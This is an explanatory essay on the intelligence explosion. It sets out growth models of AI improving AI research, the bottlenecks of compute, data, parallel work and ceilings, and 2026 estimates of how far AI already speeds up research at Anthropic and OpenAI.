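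The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* by Epoch AI, a research group. It compares the number of tokens OpenAI's models process in a day with the number a person processes by reading, thinking and writing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million digital workers, but only for tasks AI could already do.

These estimates would be far too high if the first AI systems to match expert researchers needed much more computing power than today's systems. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which AI has to think for thousands of seconds to do as much useful work as an expert does in one second. Ten million AI systems would then do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to close such a gap within months or a few years.

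The 17-month example starts from today's pace of improvement, so it leaves out the jump in labour. If labour increases a thousandfold and λ is 1.40, progress becomes almost 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling takes about 12 minutes. Nobody could train and test a new AI system in that time, so the equation fails in this case. Economists have checked such models against growth of a few percent a year, and Chan and colleagues warn that the models may not hold for extremely large amounts of labour.

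Eth and Davidson guess that full automation might shorten the first doubling to a month or two. If it took one month, the speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example would take about 4 months instead of 17. Even a fizzle could then be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that with a first doubling of one month and r at 0.7, each doubling would take 35 percent longer than the last, but software would still become about 30 times as good in a little under a year.

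### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff modelled a similar loop for hardware. He noted that the cost of computing was halving about every four years and assumed that the rate of halving was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the cost would halve every two years. As the cost fell, the same money would buy more artificial scientists, who would make computing cheaper still.

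He calculated when the number of scientists would become infinite. If people spent enough each year to buy the equivalent of the whole human computer science community at the initial price, it would take about four and a half years. With a tenth of that budget it would take 11 years, and with a hundredth about 21 and a half, less than five times as long as with the full budget.

Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that his equations would break down, and predicted only that the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years. But his model is more explosive than Chan and colleagues' because he assumes that improvements never get harder to find, which amounts to setting β at 0. The history of Moore's law, which Thorstad cites, contradicts this assumption.

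In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec tested how strongly computing power must depend on knowledge to produce a singularity, a point where growth becomes infinite. He began with the optimistic assumption that each addition to knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, which then produce knowledge faster. This led to a singularity. To his surprise, the singularity remained when he assumed that total computing power grew only with the square of knowledge. It disappeared when computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge.

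A sequel, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), showed that an equation of the form dA/dt = A^p has a singularity for any p above 1. A p closer to 1 only postpones it. In Chan and colleagues' example, p is 1.39, and Moravec's solution implies that software becomes about six times as good whenever the time left until month 19 halves.

### Faster than exponential but never infinite

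Ord shows that A can grow faster than exponentially without becoming infinite by any date. In the results above, it becomes infinite only because the equations raise it to a power. If dA/dt is instead A × log A, the growth rate still rises without limit, but more slowly. Each doubling of A adds about the same amount to the growth rate, whereas in Chan and colleagues' example each doubling raises it by the same percentage.

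This small change removes the singularity. In Eth and Davidson's explosion, the doubling times run 1, 3/4, 9/16 and so on, and add up to 4. With A × log A, they run roughly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. A therefore eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date.

Moravec also found this kind of growth in 2003. According to Ord, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, closely associated with the idea of a technological singularity, considered it more plausible than a true mathematical singularity because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord suggests that such growth could arise if each researcher's contribution increased with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, for example because they learned a little from each other. He admits that this is a narrow case, which even a slight tendency for ideas to get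 harder to find could rule out.

### Each round takes time

A more important correction is to include the delay between improvements. A developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help find the next improvement, whereas in the equations so far, even the slightest improvement speeds up the search immediately. Ord compares the process to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps.

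Ord calls the time it takes to go around the loop once the generation time. If it is fixed, singular growth (reaching infinity at a finite date) is impossible, because only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date and each adds a finite amount. Suppose that in Chan and colleagues' example AI improves only every three months, and each round's gain depends on the software's quality when the round begins. After 18 months the software is about 18 times as good as at the start, compared with well over 500 times in the continuous model. The software is about 110 times as good after two years and about 2,000 times as good after two and a half. Growth is still faster than exponential, since each round multiplies quality by more than the last.

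Ord's main theorem is that growth in steps is singular if and only if it meets two conditions. The generation time must shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite period, and capability must pass every finite level over those rounds.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for failing the other. If the rounds take 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year, 1/4 year and so on, no gains, however large, can produce a singularity. If the generation time shrinks slightly faster (Ord's example is 1/n^1.01 years for the nth round), even tiny, diminishing gains are enough.

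Ord illustrates this with a simplified version of Solomonoff's model. Computer speed first doubles in 2 years. AI researchers running on the faster computers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that 6 months, and so on. The intervals add up to 4 years, at which point computer speed becomes infinite.

Suppose, however, that no doubling can take less than 3 months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one also takes 3. After 4 years, when computers would have been infinitely fast without this limit, they are 32 times as fast as at the start. Their speed then grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 a year, compared with about 1.4 a year during the first doubling. The limit removes the singularity, but after 10 years the computers are still more than 500 million times as fast as at the start.

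Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through similar phases. Progress would accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, continue at a fast exponential rate once that time could shrink no further, and eventually level off as AI approached some limit. Much of the speed-up could therefore happen even if singular growth is impossible. Ord notes that AI research could become dangerously fast at just ten times its current speed, completing a decade's progress each year.

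For a software-driven intelligence explosion, the most obvious minimum is training time, since the largest training runs can now take three months or more. Davidson (2025), in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that retraining would slow the acceleration without preventing it, since better algorithms can also shorten training. In his simulations, which he presented as rough, the explosion took about three times as long if the initial training run lasted 100 days and twice as long if it lasted 30. These results are compatible with Ord's theorem as long as training runs can keep getting shorter, but they cannot get shorter forever.

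Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a similar limit using a different model. He defines a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic, which compares the strength of the feedback from better AI with the rate at which research gets harder. If the number is above 1, a small extra improvement leads to a larger one in the next development cycle, but the improvement can grow by at most that factor per cycle. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, it can grow by at most 50 percent every six months, no matter how many researchers are added. Faster growth requires a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number.

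Burtsev also shows that AI companies could together start an explosion that none could start alone. Each company's reproduction number might be below 1, but if they learned from each other's advances, the number for the whole industry could be above 1.

### More labour or more intelligence

In the standard model, A can grow a thousandfold without any AI system becoming more intelligent than a human researcher, because the computers run a thousand times as many researchers. Ord therefore calls the result a "labour explosion", and notes that no one has yet properly modelled an explosion of intelligence. He suggests treating the model as something like a lower bound, since AI developers could also make their systems more intelligent whenever that helped more than running more researchers.

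This would be a serious underestimate if greater intelligence can achieve things that more researchers cannot. Chan and colleagues suggest that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff argued that making a machine n times as powerful would raise its scientific output by much more than a factor of n, because the parts of one mind share information far more fully than separate people can.

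The model could also be too optimistic. Under the equation E = kA, labour doubles whenever A does, which is clearly true only if A measures how efficiently AI runs. But Chan and colleagues estimated λ and β from data on how efficiently developers can train AI. They call the assumption that labour grows in proportion to A "potentially questionable" in this case.

Eth and Davidson explain that the efficiency of training AI systems and the efficiency of running them can improve at different rates. If a new method lets developers match an existing system with one a tenth the size, the smaller system costs a tenth as much to run but only a hundredth as much to train, because it also needs about a tenth as much data. If all advances were like this, labour would grow only with the square root of training efficiency. The exponent λ − β in Chan and colleagues' example would then become λ/2 − β, or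 −0.31. Even with λ and β unchanged, growth would slow instead of accelerating, with each doubling taking about 24 percent longer than the last.

Eth and Davidson do not expect this, because other advances reduce only the cost of running AI, and developers can use cheaper training to build more capable systems. They also count a more capable system as a doubling of software if it adds as much research output as running twice as many copies of the old one. This makes E proportional to A by definition, but researchers then have to measure A by its effect on research output, which is much harder than measuring training costs.

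The choice of measure also matters because, as Walsh objected, the same growth can look exponential on one scale and linear on another. Ord points out that singular growth, in which a quantity passes every finite level by some date, is less sensitive to this choice because the quantity's logarithm also passes every finite level by that date. But an improvement that is infinite on one scale can be finite on a scale with a maximum. If a machine makes mistakes less and less often until it makes none, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate reaches only 100 percent.

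Ord makes the same point about the time horizon that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, uses to track progress. The time horizon is the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take people. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in METR's tests, but AI might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from experience.

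### What a finite record can show

Measuring returns over a limited period cannot establish or rule out singular growth, which depends on the returns at every later level of A. Ord describes an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by 10 percentage points, the measure would still be finite at every date, even though the first three months look like the beginning of a singularity.

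The opposite error is also possible, because a process heading for infinity can look like Moore's law for most of its history. Moravec's 1999 paper gives an example. In the version he considered most realistic, people keep improving computers at a steady pace while the computers contribute more and more. If people alone could double computer speed every two years, then ten years before the singularity computers would be only about 3 percent faster than under the old trend, and four years before it they would be a third faster.

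Burtsev similarly concludes that the start of self-amplifying progress is hard to detect. The acceleration is too slight to notice when the reproduction number has only just passed 1, and more money, chips and people may produce rapid progress while the number is still below 1.

Measuring r is still useful, because Ord accepts returns above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and returns below 1 as some evidence against it. But small differences in r near 1 lead to very different outcomes, and measures of AI capability are too noisy to detect those differences. He therefore recommends also tracking the trend in returns and how far the generation time can fall. AI companies already know how long their training rounds take, and he suggests that governments could require them to report those times.

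## What could slow or stop the feedback loop?

New ideas may get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows. That workforce may also run short of compute for experiments, of data, or of people for the tasks that AI cannot do. Training takes time, research is hard to divide among millions of workers, and capability may have a ceiling. The most serious constraint is probably compute for experiments. A standard correction for this shortage lowers the main estimates of r, the returns to research effort, from above 1 to below 1.

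### Do ideas run out too fast?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues studied fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. They found that it took more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress. (Thorstad's figure for Moore's law, an eighteenfold rise in effort, comes from their work.)

Those fields relied on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly. Chan and colleagues note that the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. They calculate that if AI did all the research, even today's efficiency gains would expand the workforce a hundredfold within months or years. Progress can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as r stays above 1.

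If r is 1, software quality doubles each time research effort doubles, and if r is 2, it quadruples. Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared its growth with existing estimates of how fast software had improved.

The central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90 percent interval (the range with a 90 percent chance of containing the true value, given the model used for the estimate) is 1.069 to 3.212. For the other two areas, the intervals are 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, so r could easily be below 1 there.

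Counting papers in one area misses ideas that come from another. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses "residual connections", which owe much to computer vision. So Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by the resources of a single company, OpenAI, from 2022 to 2025. Each year, its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as they assume, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, get a value of about 1 from similar data.

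This method, by contrast, leaves out the academic research that companies draw on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. Most estimates also cover only pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. They miss gains from later training and from better tools for AI to use, which Chan and colleagues point out could also make the true value of r higher.

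A bias in the other direction may matter more. Some of the past improvement in software depended on very fast growth in compute. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small language models with and without well-known innovations. An earlier study had estimated that better algorithms made pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In the small models, the innovations they tested improved efficiency less than tenfold in total.

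Gundlach and colleagues attribute much of the difference to innovations that help more at larger scales. A transformer needed about an eighth as much compute as an LSTM, the older design it replaced, to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolating to the compute levels of 2023, they estimate a 352-fold gain from this switch. Together, the switch and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data made up 88 percent of the gains they could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

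The transformer's advantage over the LSTM thus kept growing for years after the transformer was invented, because developers bought more chips. Statistics that compare new systems with old ones count this as progress in algorithms, even though it required no new ideas. In one example, the same series of models improves by 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs and not at all when compared with standard transformers. In a software-driven intelligence explosion the stock of chips is roughly fixed, so this kind of progress would mostly stop. Estimates of r from the period when the stock of chips grew rapidly are too high to the extent that they include it.

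It is hard to say how much too high, because the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation from experiments whose largest transformer had 29 million parameters. Cunningham and colleagues also cite contrary evidence. By 2026, better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700. GPT-2 was already a transformer, and the target stayed the same, so neither the switch from LSTMs nor larger models can explain that gain. However, researchers did have more and more compute for finding the improvements.

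### Experiments need compute

AI researchers would have to test their ideas, and a fixed stock of chips would limit how many tests they could run. Whether this stops the loop depends on how well extra thinking can make up for scarce compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. Two inputs are called substitutes if their elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

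Suppose that research effort depends equally on researchers and compute, and that a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no new chips. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold, because the researchers can choose and design their experiments more carefully. If the elasticity is 0.5, research effort almost doubles, and even an infinite number of researchers could only double it.

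In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires the familiar condition that r exceeds 1. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI.

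One study used spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, which measures how easily one can replace the other. With compute itself as the input, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. When the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the study's model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers would be useless without more experiments.

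The estimates differ because one uses the price of computing and the other uses the price of an experiment nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and these prices moved in opposite directions relative to researchers' wages. Computing became much cheaper, yet the companies spent a growing share of their research money on it, as firms do when they can substitute the cheaper input for the other. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly that size became more expensive. On this measure, the companies spent a growing share on the input whose price was rising, as firms do when they cannot replace it.

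The data are too weak to decide between the two. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They also assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The exact fraction does not matter if it stayed constant, but if it changed much, both estimates could be wrong. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make compute and researchers mild complements even on the more favourable measure.

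An elasticity of 1 lies between these cases, and Ho and Whitfill applied it to their results. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort and does not grow, r falls to a third of its original value. Their central estimates of r then drop from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, too low for the feedback loop to sustain itself.

The main reply is that useful experiments can be small. Developers already use small training runs to predict how large ones will turn out, and Chan and colleagues think more research could improve these predictions. Automated researchers that predicted better would get more information from the same chips. But Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that an innovation as important as the transformer can look modest in a small test. Some ideas may improve large models despite making small ones worse.

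A second reply is that even if researchers and compute are complements, software progress could still speed up a lot before reaching a limit. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a formula in which the elasticity is about 0.83. Under this formula, unlimited superintelligent researchers with no extra compute would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast. At that pace, two and a half years of progress would take a month. So an elasticity below 1 rules out endless acceleration, but whether it also rules out an intelligence explosion in Chan and colleagues' sense depends on how far below 1 it is.

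### Tasks that only people can do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent on work that AI can take over and 10 on work that only people can do, such as deciding which results to trust. If AI does its part ten times as fast as people did, the project takes 19 days. If AI is a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, and even if AI is infinitely fast, it takes 10. AI can therefore speed up the research at most tenfold, the same limit as in Thorstad's bottleneck example.

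The limit rises if AI learns to do more of the work. If people are needed for only one of the 100 days, research can become up to a hundred times as fast. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones models AI's effect on a field using three quantities: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models how AI's efficiency and capability change over time. Greater efficiency lets the same compute do more AI research, while greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. In the 100-day project, efficiency brings the speed-up closer to the limit and capability raises the limit. Progress keeps accelerating only if the human share shrinks quickly enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

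In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion for a whole network of industries. In their model, hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. Chan and colleagues caution that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much they will slow the rest.

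The network matters because progress in one field can make up for diminishing returns in another, so two fields that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. For example, a 1 percent improvement in software might speed up software research by 0.8 percent and chip research by 0.3 percent, while a 1 percent improvement in chips might speed up chip research by 0.8 percent and software research by 0.3 percent. If only software improves, software research speeds up by less than the software has improved, so software's growth rate falls. If both improve by 1 percent, research in each field speeds up by 1.1 percent, and both growth rates rise.

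Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, they automated all software research and only 5 percent of other research, and growth reached a singularity within six years. This shows that slowing software progress alone might not be enough to prevent an explosion. The simulation isn't evidence for a software-driven explosion, since it relies on hardware and the wider economy.

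In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the research organisation Forethought puts the chance that the software loop could sustain accelerating progress by itself at about 50 percent. It gives about 65 percent for a loop in which AI improves chip technology and about 80 percent for one in which AI expands chip production. These figures are rough judgements. The two chip loops have better odds but are slower, because they have to wait for factories.

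Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much each improvement in AI raises research productivity overall, so they don't need to list the difficult tasks. Doubling the efficiency of training adds about 4.5 points on a capability index from Epoch AI. They calculate that acceleration can sustain itself if each point raises research productivity by at least 15 percent, which roughly doubles productivity over 4.5 points. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9 percent since coding agents appeared, and they think this gain has been rising.

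### Data

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues expect internet data to limit progress after 2028, because new data are accumulating too slowly to sustain even today's pace. People may also struggle to write useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers have partly escaped this limit. Their systems attempt problems, a computer checks the answers, and the systems learn from the attempts that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well because an AI agent can change a training procedure and measure the result. In biology, testing an idea may require a slow and expensive laboratory experiment.

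*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, reports a disagreement about whether money can remove the bottleneck. Davidson expects developers to buy the data they need: "The market economy will find a way." Tom Reed, a former researcher at the governance institute GovAI, replies that AI needs data to master research in the first place. Writing clean code, designing experiments and judging which ideas are promising are separate skills, and each takes real-world experience to learn.

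Reed's objection is strongest for judgement about research directions, because the value of a direction may become clear only after months of work, whereas a computer can test code in seconds. Ho and Whitfill want experiments that measure how much of past software progress came from better data. If most of it did, they would consider an intelligence explosion less likely.

Scarce data could also limit which abilities an intelligence explosion improves. Cunningham and colleagues describe a case in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at other valuable work, for which data are scarce. The feedback loop would then run at full strength without producing superintelligence. Chalmers left open whether an ability that amplifies itself would also improve the abilities that people care about.

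### Training runs and crowded laboratories

Long training runs also slow the loop by lengthening each cycle. Developers can partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly with further training instead of starting again. Better algorithms also shorten the runs. If training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' example, a three-month run shrinks to one month after about seven months of progress. But the shorter run only reproduces the old system's abilities, because the developer has used the efficiency gains to save time instead of building a better system. Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either workaround can reduce the delay.

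A broader limit is that extra researchers help only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results, as the economist Phil Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can always make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but doing the same research twice doesn't help, because two copies of the same blueprint are worth no more than one.

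The standard growth equation allows for some duplication, but it still assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. That is why it gave a first doubling time of 12 minutes for a workforce a thousand times larger. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory, whose productivity no number of today's engineers could double in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls tools that let researchers work side by side parallelisation technology, and thinks that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology.

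If the technology for coordinating researchers improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard results hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the software itself, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making progress accelerate indefinitely. In that case, an r above 1 would be necessary for an explosion but not sufficient. Trammell thinks researchers have usually been scarcer than the means of coordinating them, so past data reveal little about how much coordination could limit progress.

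AI research has both kinds of obstacle. Each experiment includes calculations that must wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but do not make any single one finish sooner. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results. They have some advantages over people, since new copies need no training and can share code and records instantly. Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, followed by a slower rise. For now, copies of one system also share the same biases, as the critic of an all-Ava company feared. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

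Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show when additional agents start to duplicate work. But it may be too early for this test to settle the question. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, a response to Ho and Whitfill's call for experiments, points out that current systems probably cannot do all of AI research. They will therefore show diminishing returns, even if a system that could do all of it would not.

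### Ceilings

Software cannot improve forever, so r must eventually fall below 1. Chan and colleagues are uncertain how much progress is possible before then. Ord compares the likely path to an S-curve, which rises steeply and then flattens. If the curve flattens only when AI is many orders of magnitude more capable than it is today, the explosive-growth model could be accurate for almost the whole rise, even if that rise is short.

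Some parts of the software are already close to their limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If kernels already run at 50 percent of maximum efficiency, they can only become twice as efficient. AI may make its fastest gains in work of this kind, because the results are easy to check. This would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the easy components are nearly perfect and then slows to the pace of the others.

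In Chan and colleagues' 17-month example, progress becomes ten times as fast only once software is about 370 times as good as at the start. If software could become at most ten times as good, progress would never exceed about two and a half times its initial pace.

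## How much AI research does AI already do, and has progress sped up?

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and runs many of their experiments. Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did before late 2025, mostly because of AI. AI is still worse than people at choosing research goals, and its contribution is probably too small to keep progress accelerating without more people and chips.

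### What the companies count

In May 2026, Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic explains in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that the figure is the share of production code lines it can trace to Claude. The true share is probably higher, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and the remaining lines include code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

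This measure weights every line of code equally, so a line of routine test code counts as much as the line that makes a new training method work. It also leaves out the work of deciding what to build.

Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Some of the extra code does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error to a thousandth of its former rate. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this, but Anthropic would not have given an engineer that much time for it, so the fixes did not save four years of work.

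Chan and colleagues cite a more demanding measure, the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 Anthropic report by Marina Favaro and Peter Wright, puts this share at 1 percent in March 2026 and 26 percent in August. This comes closer to measuring automation than the share of code does, because it excludes work that an engineer guides step by step. But people probably hand over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check first, so the remaining 74 percent may be harder to automate.

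OpenAI reports in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which can be split among several agents. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The figure measures how heavily OpenAI uses agents, not how much research they produce, because eight hours spent on a failed attempt count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one.

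OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

The company's other data suggest that those two goals are far apart. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of work, from deciding what to study to communicating the results. Between January and August, every type grew, including technical help and the monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the total. People also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had also grown, so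 agents may not account for the whole increase.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the research

Suppose a research project takes ten days, five for writing code and five for everything else, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI does 80 percent of the coding instantly, the project takes six days, so research is about 1.7 times as fast. If someone needs an extra day to review the AI's code, the project takes seven days and the speedup falls to about 1.4 times. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck at the company.

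Even if AI wrote all the code instantly and perfectly, the project would still take five days. But when code takes little time to write, researchers can design their projects differently and use more code to save time elsewhere. For instance, they can write a program that checks results they used to check by hand.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, tried to allow for this when he estimated what Anthropic's eightfold increase in code meant for its researchers. Kwa (2026) assumed that they had spent half their time coding before AI, and used a standard economic formula:

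researcher output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. This factor changes little if code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work, staying between 2.75 and 2.91 for elasticities of substitution from 0.5 to 2.

The eightfold increase in code is evidence that code can replace some other research work. If every project needed fixed amounts of code and other work, even instant coding would free only the half of the day that researchers used to spend on it. They could then finish at most twice as many projects, which would need only twice as much code. Since they produced eight times as much, they must either have replaced other work with code or have written a lot of code they didn't need.

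Kwa takes the second possibility seriously. In an early-2025 METR trial, software developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks when they could use AI, although this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same extent, a version of his model that separates routine from high-stakes code implies that researcher output is about 1.8 to 2.1 times what it would be without AI. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has similarly guessed that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 percent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Kwa's own best estimate is about 2.5 times.

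Faster researchers do not speed up progress by the same factor, because they also need compute for experiments. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

research speed = researcher output^0.55 × compute^0.45

With compute fixed, a 2.8-fold rise in researcher output makes research 1.8 times as fast. Eight times as much code therefore less than doubles the rate of progress, and correcting for padding in the code would lower that estimate further. This fits Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that the speed-up due to AI was "well short of" a doubling.

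The conversion from researchers' speed to overall progress is the weakest part of this calculation. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would without AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic had also estimated that it would take a gain roughly ten times larger to double the overall pace of progress. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt rejects this and guesses that researchers working five times as fast would be enough. If each conversion follows a formula of the same type, the staff's answer implies very different rates of progress:

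| Conversion | Researcher speed-up that doubles progress | Progress if researchers are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Formula that Kwa uses | 3.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Greenblatt's guess | 5 times | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic's estimate | About 40 times | 1.3 times |

Anthropic acknowledges that the staff's answer may also be too high. METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In METR's own survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing at most twice as much value.

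### Has progress itself sped up?

Researchers can avoid these conversions by measuring how quickly the models improve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough attempt by outsiders to do this. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.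 METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI caused 80 percent of a rise from 1 to 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times that pace without AI. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6, not far from the 1.8 that Kwa's formulas give using entirely different data.

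This evidence calls for caution because the benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR reached its judgement. Progress can also accelerate for reasons that have little to do with automated research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates an earlier acceleration to April 2024, when the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast as before. This roughly coincided with the rise of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and came almost a year before Claude Code. METR's comparison period begins at about the time of that earlier acceleration, so the recent doubling at Anthropic is relative to a pace that was already fast.

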